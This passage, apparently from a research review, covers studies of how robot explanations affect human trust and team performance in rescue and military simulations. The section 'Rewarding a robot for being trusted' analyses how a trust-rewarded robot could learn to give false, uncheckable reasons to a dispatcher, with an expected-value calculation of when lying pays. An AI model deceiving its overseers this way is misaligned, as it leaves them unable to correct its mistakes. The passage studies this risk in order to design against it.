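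Later team studies have mostly found the same mismatch between what people report and how well teams perform. Chiou and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of victims identified. In Kap's experiment, the more popular explanation styles raised trust, but teams did not save significantly more survivors. Winikoff's contrastive explanations led to more trust than full explanations, but not significantly more than no explanation.

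Kox and colleagues (2024) also found a benefit for trust but none for performance. Eighty-two people followed a robot through a virtual military mission while counting barrels that might be bombs. During the mission, the robot left the planned route. It gave half the participants regular updates and explained that a dried-up river had opened a faster way, but told the rest nothing. Trust fell when the silent robot changed route but held steady when the robot explained, leaving a gap of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Barrel counts and reported workload didn't differ significantly between the groups.

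The mission had two endings, which makes the study a useful test of warranted trust. Half the participants learned that the riverbed was dry and the team had arrived early. The others learned that it hadn't dried fully, that quicksand blocked the crossing and that the mission had failed. Just before they found out, people who had heard the explanation trusted the robot about equally in both versions (p = 0.506). This was to be expected, because they had heard the same words and couldn't see the river. The explanation therefore protected trust even when the robot was mistaken. After participants learned the outcome, trust was 1.6 points lower on average among those whose mission had failed, whether or not the robot had explained itself.

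Operators don't always get that correction during a rescue. If R leaves the school for an empty garage, the dispatcher may never learn that the reason was wrong unless someone records what R found there.

### Which reasons repair trust

Esterwood describes four common trust repair strategies, which a robot can use after it has lost someone's trust, and how researchers think each one works. Apologies encourage people to forgive, promises shift attention from the past to the future, and explanations inform people about what went wrong. Denials shift the blame elsewhere and are thought to work by misinforming people.

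Esterwood and Lionel Robert compared apologies, explanations, promises and denials as ways to repair trust in a simulated warehouse robot that sometimes picked the wrong box. In their study of 240 people, no strategy fully repaired the robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023, *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!*). Denials did worst, and the other three did about equally well. The researchers measured trustworthiness only once, so they can't tell how it changed from one mistake to the next.

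R could also lose trust by deferring the school search three times in a day. But the warehouse robot was plainly wrong each time, whereas R might have a good reason each time, so we can't tell from the experiment whether three justified deferrals would do as much damage. R could also lose trust by breaking a promise. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites an earlier study in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that didn't respond. If R isn't sure it can reach the school by minute 53, it should say so.

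Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot arm that failed three times. Trust and perceived intelligence fell less when the robot repeated the same failure than when it failed in three different ways. People also gave higher ratings to a robot that acknowledged its failures, even if it said only that something might have gone wrong, which told them almost nothing about the cause.

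When a robot's behaviour is unexpected but not an error, the content of the reason seems to matter more. In *Explanations and trust* (2023), 148 people watched videos of a search and rescue robot that left its planned path. Trust fell least when the explanation gave the reason for the change and showed that the robot was aware of its surroundings. R's report of a collapsed bridge and rising water would do both.

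People may also prefer explanations that cite some kinds of cause over others. In Bai and Chen's 2024 experiment, as Webb and colleagues summarise it, a robot departed from a person's directions during a navigation task. Blaming external factors repaired trust best, and attributing the departure to a failure of integrity repaired it least.

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared an error with a deliberate decision. Forty-four students each went on two virtual missions with a partner, either a human or a robot, that was supposed to guide them past explosives. In each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. The partner then explained in one mission that its sensor had been too weak to detect the danger, and in the other that it had chosen the quickest route to save time.

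| Mean rating, 1 to 5 | Weak sensor: before and after explanation | Deliberate choice: before and after explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2.4, then 3.0 | 2.4, then 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.1, then 3.8 | 3.2, then 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.0, then 3.8 | 3.1, then 3.2 |

The sensor explanation improved the partner's ratings for ability, integrity and benevolence. Explaining the choice improved only the ability rating, left the integrity rating about the same and lowered the benevolence rating. The pattern was the same for human and robot partners. The sensor explanation also admitted a failure, so it may have worked partly as an apology.

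These poor results may not apply to R. R also has to explain a deliberate choice, but it delays a search to save a life, while the partner put the participant in danger to save a few minutes. The robot in the firefighting game also made a choice, and trust recovered almost completely after its explanation, though that game continued through several more shared tasks, which gave trust longer to recover. The priority behind a choice probably matters as much as the fact that the robot made one, but no single experiment here compared the two.

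### Rewarding a robot for being trusted

A robot trained to choose whichever explanation produces the highest trust rating could learn to blame its sensors even when it had made a choice. In the study of explosives, the partner's guidance and the explosion were scripted, and the explanation that blamed the sensors scored 0.6 points higher for integrity than the one that described a choice.

Whether this pays depends on the risk of discovery. Let q be the probability that the person finds out and L the trust the robot then loses. The expected benefit of the false reason is

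(3.8 − 3.2) − q × L

If L is 2 points, for example, giving the false reason has a net benefit whenever the chance of discovery is below 30%. A dispatcher who can't see the scene and has twenty agents to supervise may well detect fewer than 30% of false reasons.

None of the experiments above trained a robot this way, so this is a prediction. The poor results for denials suggest that a robot wouldn't learn to use every kind of falsehood. The people in the warehouse could see that the robot had brought the wrong box, which may be why its denials failed. A robot would do better with false reasons that nobody could check.

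R might gain little by lying, because its true reason is sympathetic. A robot has more to gain by lying when its true reason would reflect badly on it, such as when it left its task because it mistook a boiler for a person. The dispatcher most needs the truth in such a case, because the robot may make the same mistake again.

If a designer rewards trust, a rule against false statements wouldn't be enough. "The bridge is down" is true, and it gives an external cause, the kind of explanation that worked best in Bai and Chen's experiment, but it isn't why R went to the garage. The designer would also have to test whether each stated reason actually changed the agent's decision.

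A safer design would take the reason from the decision log and let the robot learn only how to word it, how much detail to add and when to send it. The robot could still learn to bury an awkward fact at the end of a message. Designers could reduce this problem by rewarding the robot for something other than trust, such as whether the dispatcher correctly predicts its next action, or accepts its sound decisions and stops its mistaken ones.

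Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, also argue that teams should keep trust at a level that is good enough for the task rather than maximize it, and should lower it when a robot is becoming a poor match for the work. A team can also give people more control so that it needs to trust the robot less. For example, they think a robot that must choose between its task and helping a civilian evacuate should ideally pass that choice to a human teammate, whereas the robot in the firefighting game made it alone. R has too little time to wait for an answer, but it can let the dispatcher overrule it.

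### Outcomes that experiments rarely measure

Most of these experiments measured what people thought of the robot. Some also measured finishing times, the number of victims found, workload, or how well people understood what was happening. Far fewer measured what people did next with the robot and the rest of the team.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a study of construction-style tasks, reports that "willingness to reallocate" dropped after as few as two errors. This seems to mean that people became less willing to give the robot more work. This measure is closer to a dispatcher's decision than a trust score is, but a dispatcher who stops using a robot may be right or wrong to do so.

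The outcome that matters to R's dispatcher is better use of robots, crews and ambulances. The firefighting game and both of Kox's experiments couldn't measure whether explanations improve this, because participants couldn't reassign anyone. Kox and colleagues (2024) suggest that future studies make participants supervisors who can delegate tasks and change plans.

An experiment could have each participant direct several robots, some of which defer tasks for good reasons and some because of faulty readings. The robots could report only the change, the change and the reason, or the change, the reason and a new arrival time. Researchers could then measure how long a school waits for a searcher and count how many ambulances head for a collapsed bridge, how many sound rescues the participant cancels and how many mistaken ones go ahead. A good explanation from a robot with a faulty reading should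 lower the participant's trust in that robot early enough for them to send another.
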